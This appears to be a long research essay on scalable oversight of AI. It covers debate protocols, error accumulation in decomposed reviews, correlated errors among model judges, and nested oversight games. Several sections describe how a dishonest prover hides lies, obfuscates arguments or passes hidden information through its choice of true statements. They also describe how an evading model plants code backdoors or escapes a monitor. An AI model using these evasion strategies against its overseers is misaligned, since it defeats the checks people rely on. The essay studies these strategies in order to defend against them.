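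A dishonest estimator says 0%, so the prover gets nothing at first and replies "too low". If the estimator then admits that six papers support the drug, it contradicts its own 0% and the prover gains 1/3. To stay consistent, it can instead say that two of the six papers, picked at random, don't support the drug. Then no majority supports the drug, whichever two are picked, and each of the six papers has a 2/3 probability of supporting it. The prover picks one of the six and says "too low" again. A person confirms that the paper supports the drug, and the prover gains 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Either way, the estimator loses three times as much as it would have by being honest.

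Suppose a dishonest prover claims that none of ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator answers that exactly one does and that each is equally likely, so it gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. If the prover continues with one range and splits it into ten parts, the estimator gives each part 99%, then 99.9% at the next level, and so on. At the leaf, the estimate is almost exactly right, so the prover earns next to nothing and the estimator wins without knowing the factor.

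Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover strategy there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the width of the split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and infeasibly large for 99, so the splits have to be narrow. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but we would have to find it through training. Because the estimator depends on the prover, the paper recommends updating it several times in training for each update of the prover. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the estimator can still be wrong on some of them.

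### Stability and the correction of July 2026

An honest prover can be sure of its reward only if the split is *ρ-stable*. In a ρ-stable split, if each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the aggregator's result changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. In the example of the nine papers, ρ is 3, so an estimator can make the majority fail every time only if it is off by at least 1/3 on some paper.

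When every subclaim has to be true, the estimator can hide its error much better. With nine true subclaims, it can deny the main claim by saying that exactly one of them is false, which puts each estimate off by only 1/9. After a second such level, the error is 1/81. If the protocol is designed for ρ = 3, the honest prover then gets 1/81 instead of the 1/27 it would get with an honest estimator, which is too little for the protocol to distinguish its true argument from an obfuscated one.

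Three of the present authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The corrected definition of stability limits changes in *marginal* probabilities instead of *conditional* ones. A subclaim's marginal probability is its chance of being true when taken by itself, while its conditional probability is its chance of being true given the answers to other subclaims. Suppose the estimator assigns probability 1 to exactly one of nine subclaims being false, and each marginal probability is off by only 1/9. Given that the first eight are true, the estimator's probability that the ninth is true is 0, which is off by 1. The original definition treats this as a large error, even though the prover can challenge only a marginal probability, which is almost right.

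### How well a lie can hide

Stability is the same as *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Li, Xun and colleagues (October 2026) used this connection to build a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

Take the prover's answers to q subclaims. A *sensitive block* is a set B of subclaims for which reversing all the answers in B at once would change the aggregator's result. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the solution of a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a sum under linear constraints. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B:

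- Maximize the sum of all w_B.
- Every w_B must be at least 0.
- For each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i must add up to at most 1.

The weights describe a dishonest prover's best strategy for avoiding detection. The prover picks a block B at random, with probability w_B/ρ, and lies about exactly the subclaims in that block. The result is always wrong, but each answer is a lie with probability at most 1/ρ.

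Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same solution. Here the dual gives a weight t_i to each subclaim:

- Minimize the sum of all t_i.
- Every t_i must be at least 0.
- For each sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B must add up to at least 1.

The opponent can use these weights to choose which subclaim to check. If it picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ, its choice falls in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. It therefore has at least that chance of picking a subclaim the prover lied about, wherever the lies are.

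Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support a statistical method, and the prover says that 66 of them do. A majority needs 50, so the claim can be false only if at least 17 of these 66 answers are lies. Giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 satisfies the dual, with a total of 66/17. Equal weights on all blocks of 17 papers give the same total in the first program, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the method, one lie is enough to make the claim false, and ρ is 50. If the claim is that all 99 papers support the method, ρ is 99.

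The best weights are sometimes unequal. Suppose a software change is safe if a security audit is clean and most of nine reviewers approve, and the prover says that all ten answers are yes. The audit alone can reverse the verdict, so it needs a weight of 1. Five reviewers together can also reverse it, so each reviewer gets 1/5, for a total weight of 2.8. The opponent therefore picks the audit 36% of the time and each reviewer about 7% of the time. Picking uniformly would test the audit only 10% of the time.

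Chen, Kalai and Xi's condition for sampling is a special case with equal weights, in which a robustness of ε guarantees that ρ is at most 1/ε.

### Catching a lie without knowing where it is

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator and a limit for ρ. The prover answers the main question. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers them. It loses at once if the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into its answer for the current claim.
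2. The opponent solves the dual program for these answers. If ρ exceeds the limit, the prover loses.
3. The opponent picks one subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights t_i, and this becomes the current claim.

After d rounds, a person judges the leaf. The prover wins if its answer agrees with the person's, and otherwise the opponent wins.

To prove that this catches lies, suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims it has answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers to all the subclaims would have given the correct answer to the claim. Reversing the answers in B makes every answer correct, which changes the aggregator's result, so B is a sensitive block. The weights in B add up to at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so the opponent picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The prover then has to defend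 that answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, the leaf contradicts the person's judgment with probability at least ρ^(−d).

With a limit of ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, each run exposes a lie with probability at least 1/64. About 190 runs, each taking one human judgment, give a 95% chance of catching it. A tree of this depth with 99 subclaims per split has 970,299 leaves. The next table gives the number of runs for other cases, assuming every split has the same ρ.

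| Aggregator and the prover's answers | ρ | Runs for a 95% chance of a catch at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99, all 99 answered "true" | 1.98 | 22 |
| Most of 99, 66 answered "true" | 3.88 | 174 |
| Most of 99, 55 answered "true" | 9.17 | about 2,300 |
| Most of 99, 50 answered "true" | 50 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | about 2.9 million |

In the last case, it would be less work to read every leaf.

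The opponent needs only the aggregator and the prover's answers. It doesn't have to know which answers are false, so obfuscation gives the prover no advantage. A prover who splits a number's possible factors into ten ranges has a ρ of 10 and loses in the first round if the limit on ρ is 4. Solving the dual is easy for a majority rule because all the papers on the same side have the same weight. It is much harder for an irregular rule with a wide split, because such a rule can have up to 2^q sensitive blocks.

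Li and colleagues also obtain a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate provides. Their guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does, so the opponent doesn't have to adapt to a particular prover.

### Why other protocols can't do much better

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the total number of questions that the opponent and the judge ask. The bound assumes that human judgment is a black box and that every leaf has a different question.

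Suppose a checker can ask at most m questions. It may see the entire tree, talk to the prover, and choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. If every aggregator in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ, then for any such checker there is a second set of human judgments that reverses the true verdict but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d.

The proof depends on how the checker divides its attention among the leaves. For a single split, if a sensitive block is drawn at random according to the weights w_B, each subclaim is in the block with probability at most 1/ρ, so the block receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention on average. Some block therefore receives at most that share. Repeating the argument inside each subclaim of this block, and so on down the tree, gives a set of leaves that can reverse the verdict but receives at most ρ^(−d) of the checker's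 attention. If the judgments on these leaves change, the checker will notice only if it asks about one of them.

To be right 95% of the time in both situations, a checker must ask at least 0.9 · ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 58 questions, and the protocol uses about 190. This minimum and the protocol's count differ by a constant factor at any tree depth.

The bound applies to the opponent's work as well as the judge's. An AI system that predicts human judgments accurately could search the leaves itself and ask a person about only one of them, but in this model each prediction counts as a question.

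Real reviews may be easier than the bound suggests. If all 99 leaves contain the same question, one answer settles them, and leaves in a real tree often depend on shared facts. People's answers to similar questions are also related, and a better protocol might use this. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment, as the classical interactive proofs would require, but they think a weaker assumption might help.

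### The split itself has to be right

The proof that lies are caught uses the assumption that correct answers to the subclaims give a correct answer to the claim. The split that missed the shop's time-limit bug violates this assumption. All its subclaims were true, so an opponent would have had no false one to pick.

In the protocol, the aggregator can reject a split whose validity isn't clear, and the prover then loses. But the judge has to recognise that something is missing, in this case a subclaim about units. An opponent could help by pointing it out. In an example by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a coding system relies on a software library's documentation, and its opponent replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can check the version without reading the rest of the code. The October protocol doesn't allow this kind of reply, since the opponent may only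 object to the sensitivity or pick a subclaim that the prover has listed.

### True arguments that the protocols reject

Many correct arguments are delicate, like a mathematical proof that fails if one step is wrong. Both prover-estimator debate and the October protocol reject such arguments even when every part is true. They can't accept an honest delicate argument without also accepting obfuscated ones.

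Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that we should distrust any conclusion that depends on a long series of human judgments all being right. They also suggest that provers write mathematical subclaims as proofs a computer can check, and that debate handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division would work well for problems of one kind or the other. A security review doesn't fit neatly into either, because a single hole is enough to make the software unsafe, but deciding what counts as a hole can require human judgment.

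Sometimes the prover can find a more stable argument for the same claim. To show that a number is prime, it could split the possible factors into ranges, but that split is as delicate as possible. It could instead claim that the number passes the Miller–Rabin test for most of 99 random values of a. A prime passes for all of them, while a composite number passes for at most a quarter of all possible values, so a composite almost certainly fails for most of the 99. This argument has a ρ of only 1.98. The protocols need just one stable split, and training would reward a prover for finding it. But nobody has shown how often one exists for the questions that matter in oversight.

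### What the honest prover has to know

In the October protocol, an honest prover is sure to win only if it can correctly answer every subclaim that may come up, though the opponent doesn't need to know the answers. In a single debate with three levels and 99 subclaims per split, the prover gives 297 answers, far fewer than the tree's 970,299 leaves. But it must be able to answer anywhere in the tree, because the opponent chooses which branch the debate follows.

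An AI system may reach correct conclusions without being able to justify the parts. A reader's comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that learns to translate after being trained on text in only one language. Its evidence for a translation may consist of faint patterns across millions of sentences, with no subclaim that it could defend separately.

The post's partial reply is that human judgment and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a person should be able to reproduce any of the system's steps with a limited increase in length. The post admits that this increase may still make the human version too long to produce. An honest prover might then lose debates about correct claims.

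### What else a winning argument conveys

A prover can choose which true statements it uses to reach a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the prover wins with accurate evidence, but it selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge then forms a belief about the cause, which the debate was not supposed to address.

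They measure this effect in the version of doubly-efficient debate where the prover predicts percentages. The prover estimates each percentage honestly, then shifts it slightly up or down depending on a hidden yes/no fact. For K = 1, a shift below 1/2,400 barely changes its chance of winning. The information about the hidden fact grows with the square of the shift times the number of rounds, until the judge could work out the fact from the transcript. At a shift of 1/2,400, this takes on the order of six million rounds, so it is a very slow way to pass information.

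A prover can reveal a hidden fact much faster by choosing between true statements. Holland and colleagues describe a search for a marked entry in a long list, where several entries are marked and any of them is a correct answer. A prover that favours the first half of the list for "no" and the second half for "yes" can reveal the fact with a single answer. A prover in the October protocol has a similar freedom, because it decides how to split each claim.

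As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average of the prover's errors over a window of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, but a constant shift remains. A window of 256 rounds is enough to expose a shift of 1/2,400. A prover with that shift then wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge must do more work to check a whole window, and the test doesn't detect a prover that only chooses which true statements to make.

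## Mathematics of how errors accumulate

The certificate schemes and debate protocols assume that each local judgment is correct. In a review with 1,000 leaves, some judgments are likely to be wrong, and whether the verdict is still correct depends on the aggregator and on how the mistakes are related.

### Chains in which every step must be right

When mistakes are independent, the chances of getting each step right multiply. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being entirely correct, and a chain of 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

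The steps that combine answers can fail too. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the chance that a tree of depth d contains no mistake as r(d) = s · r(d−1)^q, where q is the number of subclaims per split, s is the chance that one combining step is right, and r(0) is the reliability of a leaf. With ten subclaims per split and three levels, the shop's review has 1,000 leaves and 111 combining steps. If each of these is right 99% of the time, about one review in 70,000 contains no mistake. An "all true" rule would reject nearly every safe change, because one false alarm is enough to reject it.

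For the chance of any mistake to stay below 5%, each of the 1,111 judgments can fail at most 0.0045% of the time. *Odds Law* proposes to reach this rate by checking every node repeatedly. Suppose a check passes right answers twice as often as wrong ones. Each pass doubles the odds that the answer is right, so eight independent passes raise them from 99:1 to about 25,000:1, which is enough. The number of passes needed grows slowly with the size of the tree, but they must all be independent.

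### A bound that needs no independence

Adams and Levine define the *uncertainty* of a statement as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This result, Adams's *uncertainty sum*, holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

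If five premises each have an uncertainty of 1%, the conclusion's uncertainty is therefore at most 5%. For 100 such premises the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A lottery with 100 tickets and one winner reaches this bound. For each ticket, the statement that it will lose has an uncertainty of 1%, but together these statements imply that no ticket wins, which is certainly false. At the other extreme, 100 steps might all depend on one fact and fail only when that fact is wrong, in which case the conclusion's uncertainty is 1%. If the steps fail independently, it is 63%. So we can infer very little about a long argument from knowing that each step is 99% reliable, unless we also know how the errors are related.

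The sum can also include doubt about the split, because the leaves imply the verdict only if the split is exact. "These leaves are enough" is therefore one more premise. If 1,000 leaves have an uncertainty of 0.001% each, they contribute 1%. A 5% doubt about whether a subclaim is missing, such as the one about units, raises the total to 6%, and judging the leaves better cannot bring it below 5%.

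### Majority votes among independent judges

Suppose three judges answer the same question and each is independently wrong with probability a. Their majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong (probability 3a²(1 − a)) or all three are (probability a³). The total is 3a² − 2a³. For a = 10%, this is 2.8%.

Three such panels can then vote among themselves, and so on up a tree.

| Levels of voting | Judges | Error from 10% | Error from 40% | Error from 60% |
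|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.8% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.23% | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.0016% | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.00000008% | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Voting on each leaf can repair a long chain with little extra work. If judges err 1% of the time, using nine judgments per leaf reduces the error rate to about 0.00003% per leaf, so all 1,000 leaves are correct 99.97% of the time. According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a system called MAKER used voting on every step to complete a million-step task without an observed error.

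As the last column of the table shows, majority voting makes judgments less accurate when each judge is wrong more than half the time. This is common when the task is to find a subtle error. If each reviewer notices a certain bug 30% of the time, a majority of three notices it only 21.6% of the time. Rejecting the work if any of the three finds the bug catches it 65.7% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) compared the two rules on language models that graded solutions to olympiad problems. Majority voting barely helped, but rejecting a proof on any reported error improved the grading. The stricter rule worked because the models rarely found fault with correct proofs. With reviewers who raise many false alarms, it would reject too much good work.

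### When the combining step is noisy too

People who combine answers also make mistakes. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied this problem in networks of *gates*, simple components that turn a few yes/no inputs into one yes/no output. An *ε-noisy* gate gives the opposite of its intended output with probability ε. If such a gate takes the majority of three independent inputs that are each wrong with probability a, its output is wrong with probability

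ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³).

With ε = 1%, an initial error of 10% falls to 3.7% after one level and 1.4% after two, then settles at 1.03%. With ε = 10%, voting increases the same initial error, which settles at 14.6%. With ε = 20%, even error-free inputs lead to an error of 20% after one level, 26% after two, and 30% after three. The error approaches 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

The method stops working at ε = 1/6. When the inputs are correct only slightly more than half the time, taking a majority of three multiplies their advantage over 50% by 1.5, and the noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage survives many levels only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) > 1, which requires ε < 1/6.

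Von Neumann showed how to compute reliably with three-input gates for ε below 0.73%, by alternating levels that compute with levels that correct errors. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, closed the gap up to 1/6 for *formulas*, networks in the shape of a tree. They also proved that at 1/6 or above, no arrangement of three-input gates in a tree can compute every function reliably, whatever the gates do. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact threshold for every odd number k of inputs:

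1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. For two inputs, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) puts the threshold at about 8.9%.

Two earlier results had ruled out reliable computation only at higher noise levels. Pippenger proved in 1988 that reliable computation is impossible in a tree when ε is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). Evans and Schulman's 1999 bound of 1/2 − 1/(2√k) also covers networks in which one output can feed several gates.

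| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for trees | Pippenger's bound for trees | Evans and Schulman's bound for all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 25% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 40% | 27.6% |
| 9 | 29.7% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

"Reliable" here means only that the final error rate stays below 50% by some fixed margin, no matter how large the computation is. The last gate still fails with probability ε, so if the person who gives the final verdict errs 10% of the time, the verdict is wrong at least 10% of the time.

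Below the threshold, noise requires extra depth and many more judgments. Von Neumann's construction makes a network deeper by a constant factor, and *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) explains that Evans and Schulman's results confirm this as optimal in a weak sense. They track the information about a single input. Each noisy gate preserves at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of it, while the number of paths can grow by a factor of k per level. With three inputs per gate and 10% noise, information can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1.92 per level instead of 3, so a very large computation needs at least about 1.7 times as many levels as it would without noise. For small ε, the known upper and lower bounds on the extra depth are far apart. Hajek and Weller calculate that with an error of 0.1%, using about 31% of the levels for correction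 is enough, while the best lower bound for some functions was only 0.2%.

These theorems assume that gates fail independently. Hajek and Weller's construction also requires every gate to fail with probability exactly ε. They note that if gates may also fail less often, the best known construction for three-input gates works only for failure probabilities up to about 8.4%. Thresholds for human reviewers would also need to account for difficulty, because a person weighing nine answers may well make more mistakes than one weighing three.

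### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano pointed out that failures compound in iterated amplification, because one agent's bad behavior can make a whole team behave badly. If each of a team's ten agents behaves badly 1% of the time, the team behaves badly about 10% of the time. An agent that learns to imitate this team inherits its failure rate, and after a few more rounds of amplification the rate approaches 100%.

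Christiano's proposed remedy, *reliability amplification*, resembles a majority vote among three. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the most popular ones. If each copy is bad with probability ε, two or more are bad with probability about 3ε². The harder case is when exactly one is bad, which happens with probability about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would fail a third of the time in that case, bringing the total failure rate back to about ε. If the two good copies let the bad proposal win only one time in ten, the failure rate for ε = 1% falls to about 0.3%.

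A gate has one correct output, so two working gates always agree, but two good agents may propose different good actions. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent picks among all 100 at random. If the copies can't recognise each other's good answers, voting never reduces the failure rate below 1%. In long tasks, an action may make sense only as part of a plan that one copy has in mind, so the copies would have to agree on a shared plan that the others can continue if that copy fails. The scheme also requires copies of similar ability, since one malicious superintelligence could manipulate two ordinary agents.

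Discussion takes time away from the task, so each round of voting makes the agent somewhat less capable. Christiano's plan works only if each step of capability amplification adds more capability than the accompanying rounds of voting remove. For example, if one step multiplies the failure rate by ten and one round of voting divides it by three, each step needs about 2.1 rounds to keep the failure rate from rising. Christiano considered it plausible that the gain would exceed the loss, but "definitely not a sure thing".

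The plan also treats failure as a small risk on every input. If most copies fail on some questions, voting increases the failure rate on those questions.

### Judges who share mistakes

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions contain a trap that fools every judge. On the other 950, each judge makes 50 mistakes, independently of the other judges, so each judge is wrong on 100 questions, or 10%. A majority of three is wrong on the 50 traps and about eight other questions, or 5.8%. If all the judges' errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. With nine judges the error rate is 5.0%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 5%.

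The *correlation* of two judges' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In this example, two judges are both wrong on 5.26% of the questions, while independent judges would both be wrong on 1%. Dividing the excess of 4.26% by 9%, the largest excess possible at this error rate, gives a correlation of 0.47. A standard formula converts this into a number of *effective votes*. For n judges with an average correlation of c, it is

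n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.47 amount to 1.9 effective votes, and infinitely many would amount to 2.1. The formula measures the precision of the judges' average, but the accuracy of their majority also depends on which judges make errors together. For example, three judges might err only in pairs, with each of the three pairs wrong on a different 5% of the questions. Each judge is then wrong 10% of the time, but their majority is wrong 15% of the time.

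Language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

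Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree. They found that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The preference for similar models remained after they controlled for accuracy.

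Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on a legal test. Majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

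Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three amounted to 1.4 effective votes. The correlation between leading models and weaker open ones was only 0.07, so adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Adding more independent judges therefore helps only if they are also accurate enough.

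In a split review, three models reading the same forty lines therefore add less assurance than the voting formula predicts. A test that runs the login and checkout functions together is likely to err in different ways from a model that reads them, so it adds more assurance.

### Errors that somebody selects

A reviewer who overlooks 1% of false leaves is reliable if the false leaves arise by accident. But suppose a dishonest AI can choose among 1,000 false leaves, and the reviewer always overlooks the same ten. If the AI knows which ten, it can get a false leaf accepted every time by submitting one of them.

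Adding reviewers helps less than the average error rate suggests. If three reviewers each overlook ten of the 1,000 false leaves, independently of one another, their majority accepts a randomly chosen false leaf only 0.03% of the time. But there is about a 26% chance that the majority accepts at least one of the 1,000, and the AI needs only one. If the AI can choose among a million false leaves and each reviewer still overlooks 1%, the majority will accept about 300. A more capable AI can search more false leaves, so the same panel becomes less safe even though its average error rate hasn't changed.

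Zhang and colleagues study the common case where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In earlier experiments where people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. They therefore make acceptance depend only on specific checks, and assume a limit on the chance that each check passes a false claim. This bounds the chance of accepting a false claim, however the model adapts its answers. If each check has at most a 20% chance of passing a false claim, regardless of what happened earlier, a false claim passes all five of five checks at most about 0.03% of the time. The limit must hold even for the most deceptive claim the model could construct, and an error rate from ordinary cases doesn't establish that.

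### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones in stages

Some proposals would use a trusted AI system to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This is also a chain, since one failed stage is enough to lose control. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the chain's chance of success.

They describe each stage as a game between an overseer, the *Guard*, and a system that tries to evade oversight, the *Houdini*. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess, where an advantage of 400 points means winning ten games for every one lost. The Guard wins with probability

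1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in that game. These ratings depend on a model's general ability. In the model of Engels and colleagues, they stay flat until a player is competent enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helps. The chance that oversight succeeds is the product of the Guard's chances at all stages.

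Adding a stage makes each stage easier but creates another place to fail. Suppose the final system is 1,200 points above the first overseer in general ability, game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard has an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. With a single stage, the Houdini is 400 points ahead and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With three stages of 400 points each, the Guard is 400 points ahead at every stage, and the chance of winning all three is 0.91³, or 75%. The chance of success peaks at 83% with seven stages. If the Guard has no advantage over an equally able Houdini, adding stages always lowers the chance of success. For a total gap of 400 points, it is 9% with one stage and 6% with two.

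Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games against each other. The last column gives the predicted success for a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of stages.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection by five villagers while eliminating them one by one | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its assigned answer against an opponent | 51.7% |
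| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company despite a monitor | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More encouragingly, better judges won more debates, and better debaters did not mislead them more often. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no harder to detect.

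The percentages depend on several assumptions. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. The models, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points, so even a gap of 400 requires extending the fitted lines beyond the data. They also assumed that the ratings never level off. They prompted the Houdinis to deceive, and a system that deceives on its own initiative may behave differently. They did not consider debaters who cooperate against the judge.

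Engels and colleagues also never played several stages in sequence. Multiplying the stages' estimated chances of success is correct only if each estimate still holds after the earlier stages have succeeded, and they acknowledge that dependencies between stages could make errors grow or shrink. If neighbouring generations of models share blind spots, as the measurements of Kim and Goel suggest, a new overseer may be worse at finding its successor's flaws than its rating implies. The uncertainty sum still applies whatever the dependencies, so if each of three stages fails at most 9% of the time, the chain fails at most 27% of the time. But someone has to establish the 9% against a system that is trying to evade the check.

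Engels and colleagues add that developers may have to repeat the whole process for every new generation of systems. If each repetition succeeds 83% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance that developers are still in control falls below one half after the fourth repetition.

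## Experiments in which people worked on isolated parts

The calculations about chains and votes assume an error rate for a single judgment, such as 1%. For people who see only one part of a problem, that rate has to come from experiments. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, when Ought and a team at OpenAI used people as stand-ins for future AI systems.

### Programming and reading in short shifts

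In late 2018, Ought had programmers solve puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. 98 people signed up, and they made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four of them.

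This result looks worse than it is. The attempts took about 47 hours in total, or 70 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts. Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone either.

The handovers still took a lot of time. The notes on some problems grew to ten pages, which took a whole turn to read. The longest chain had 41 players and took almost seven hours. It failed, probably because one line of code stored a wrong value for a number's first digit, and no player found that line in their ten minutes. Players made the most progress when the previous person had left them a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The next player could write the test without understanding the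 rest of the problem, because the other parts only needed to give it a number and get back a yes or no.

Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten participants had to split questions into a tree of subquestions, whereas players in the relay could organise the work however they liked. Most of the questions tested reading comprehension and came from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each question or subquestion. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that the time limit made people frantic, and that it would be better to limit how many characters each person could read and write. It judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

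Participants in both trials had to invent the parts as well as work on them, so a failure could mean either that no good split existed or that people didn't find one in time.

### Judging one step of an argument about a film

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought had an expert read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert and write a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotes. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined the case.

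The judges saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, which tests whether the split is exact. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was, which tests how well people judge leaves. The aggregator was "all true", so a claim passed only if every step did.

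Ought compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it, and at depth 2, the argument had subclaims with their own quotes. The main data set has 2,722 judgments and covers 49 reviews, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones. The average depth-2 argument had 4.2 steps, each with about seven or eight judges.

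It was hard to guess whether the claims were true. At depth 0, the median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when people had to choose, they were right about only 20 of 51.

Ought used a percentile and a threshold to turn several estimates into a pass or a fail. For example, with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, a step passes if roughly three quarters of its judges rate it above 50%. For each depth, Ought looked for the setting that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The first three rows of the table show these settings, with 51 reviews at depths 0 and 1 and 49 at depth 2. The last two rows show other settings for the same depth-2 judgments.

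| Depth and setting | False claims caught | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, best setting | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| Depth 1, best setting | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
| Depth 2, best setting | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| Depth 2, 25th percentile above 50% | 16 of 25 | 12 of 24 |
| Depth 2, median above 75% | 21 of 25 | 18 of 24 |

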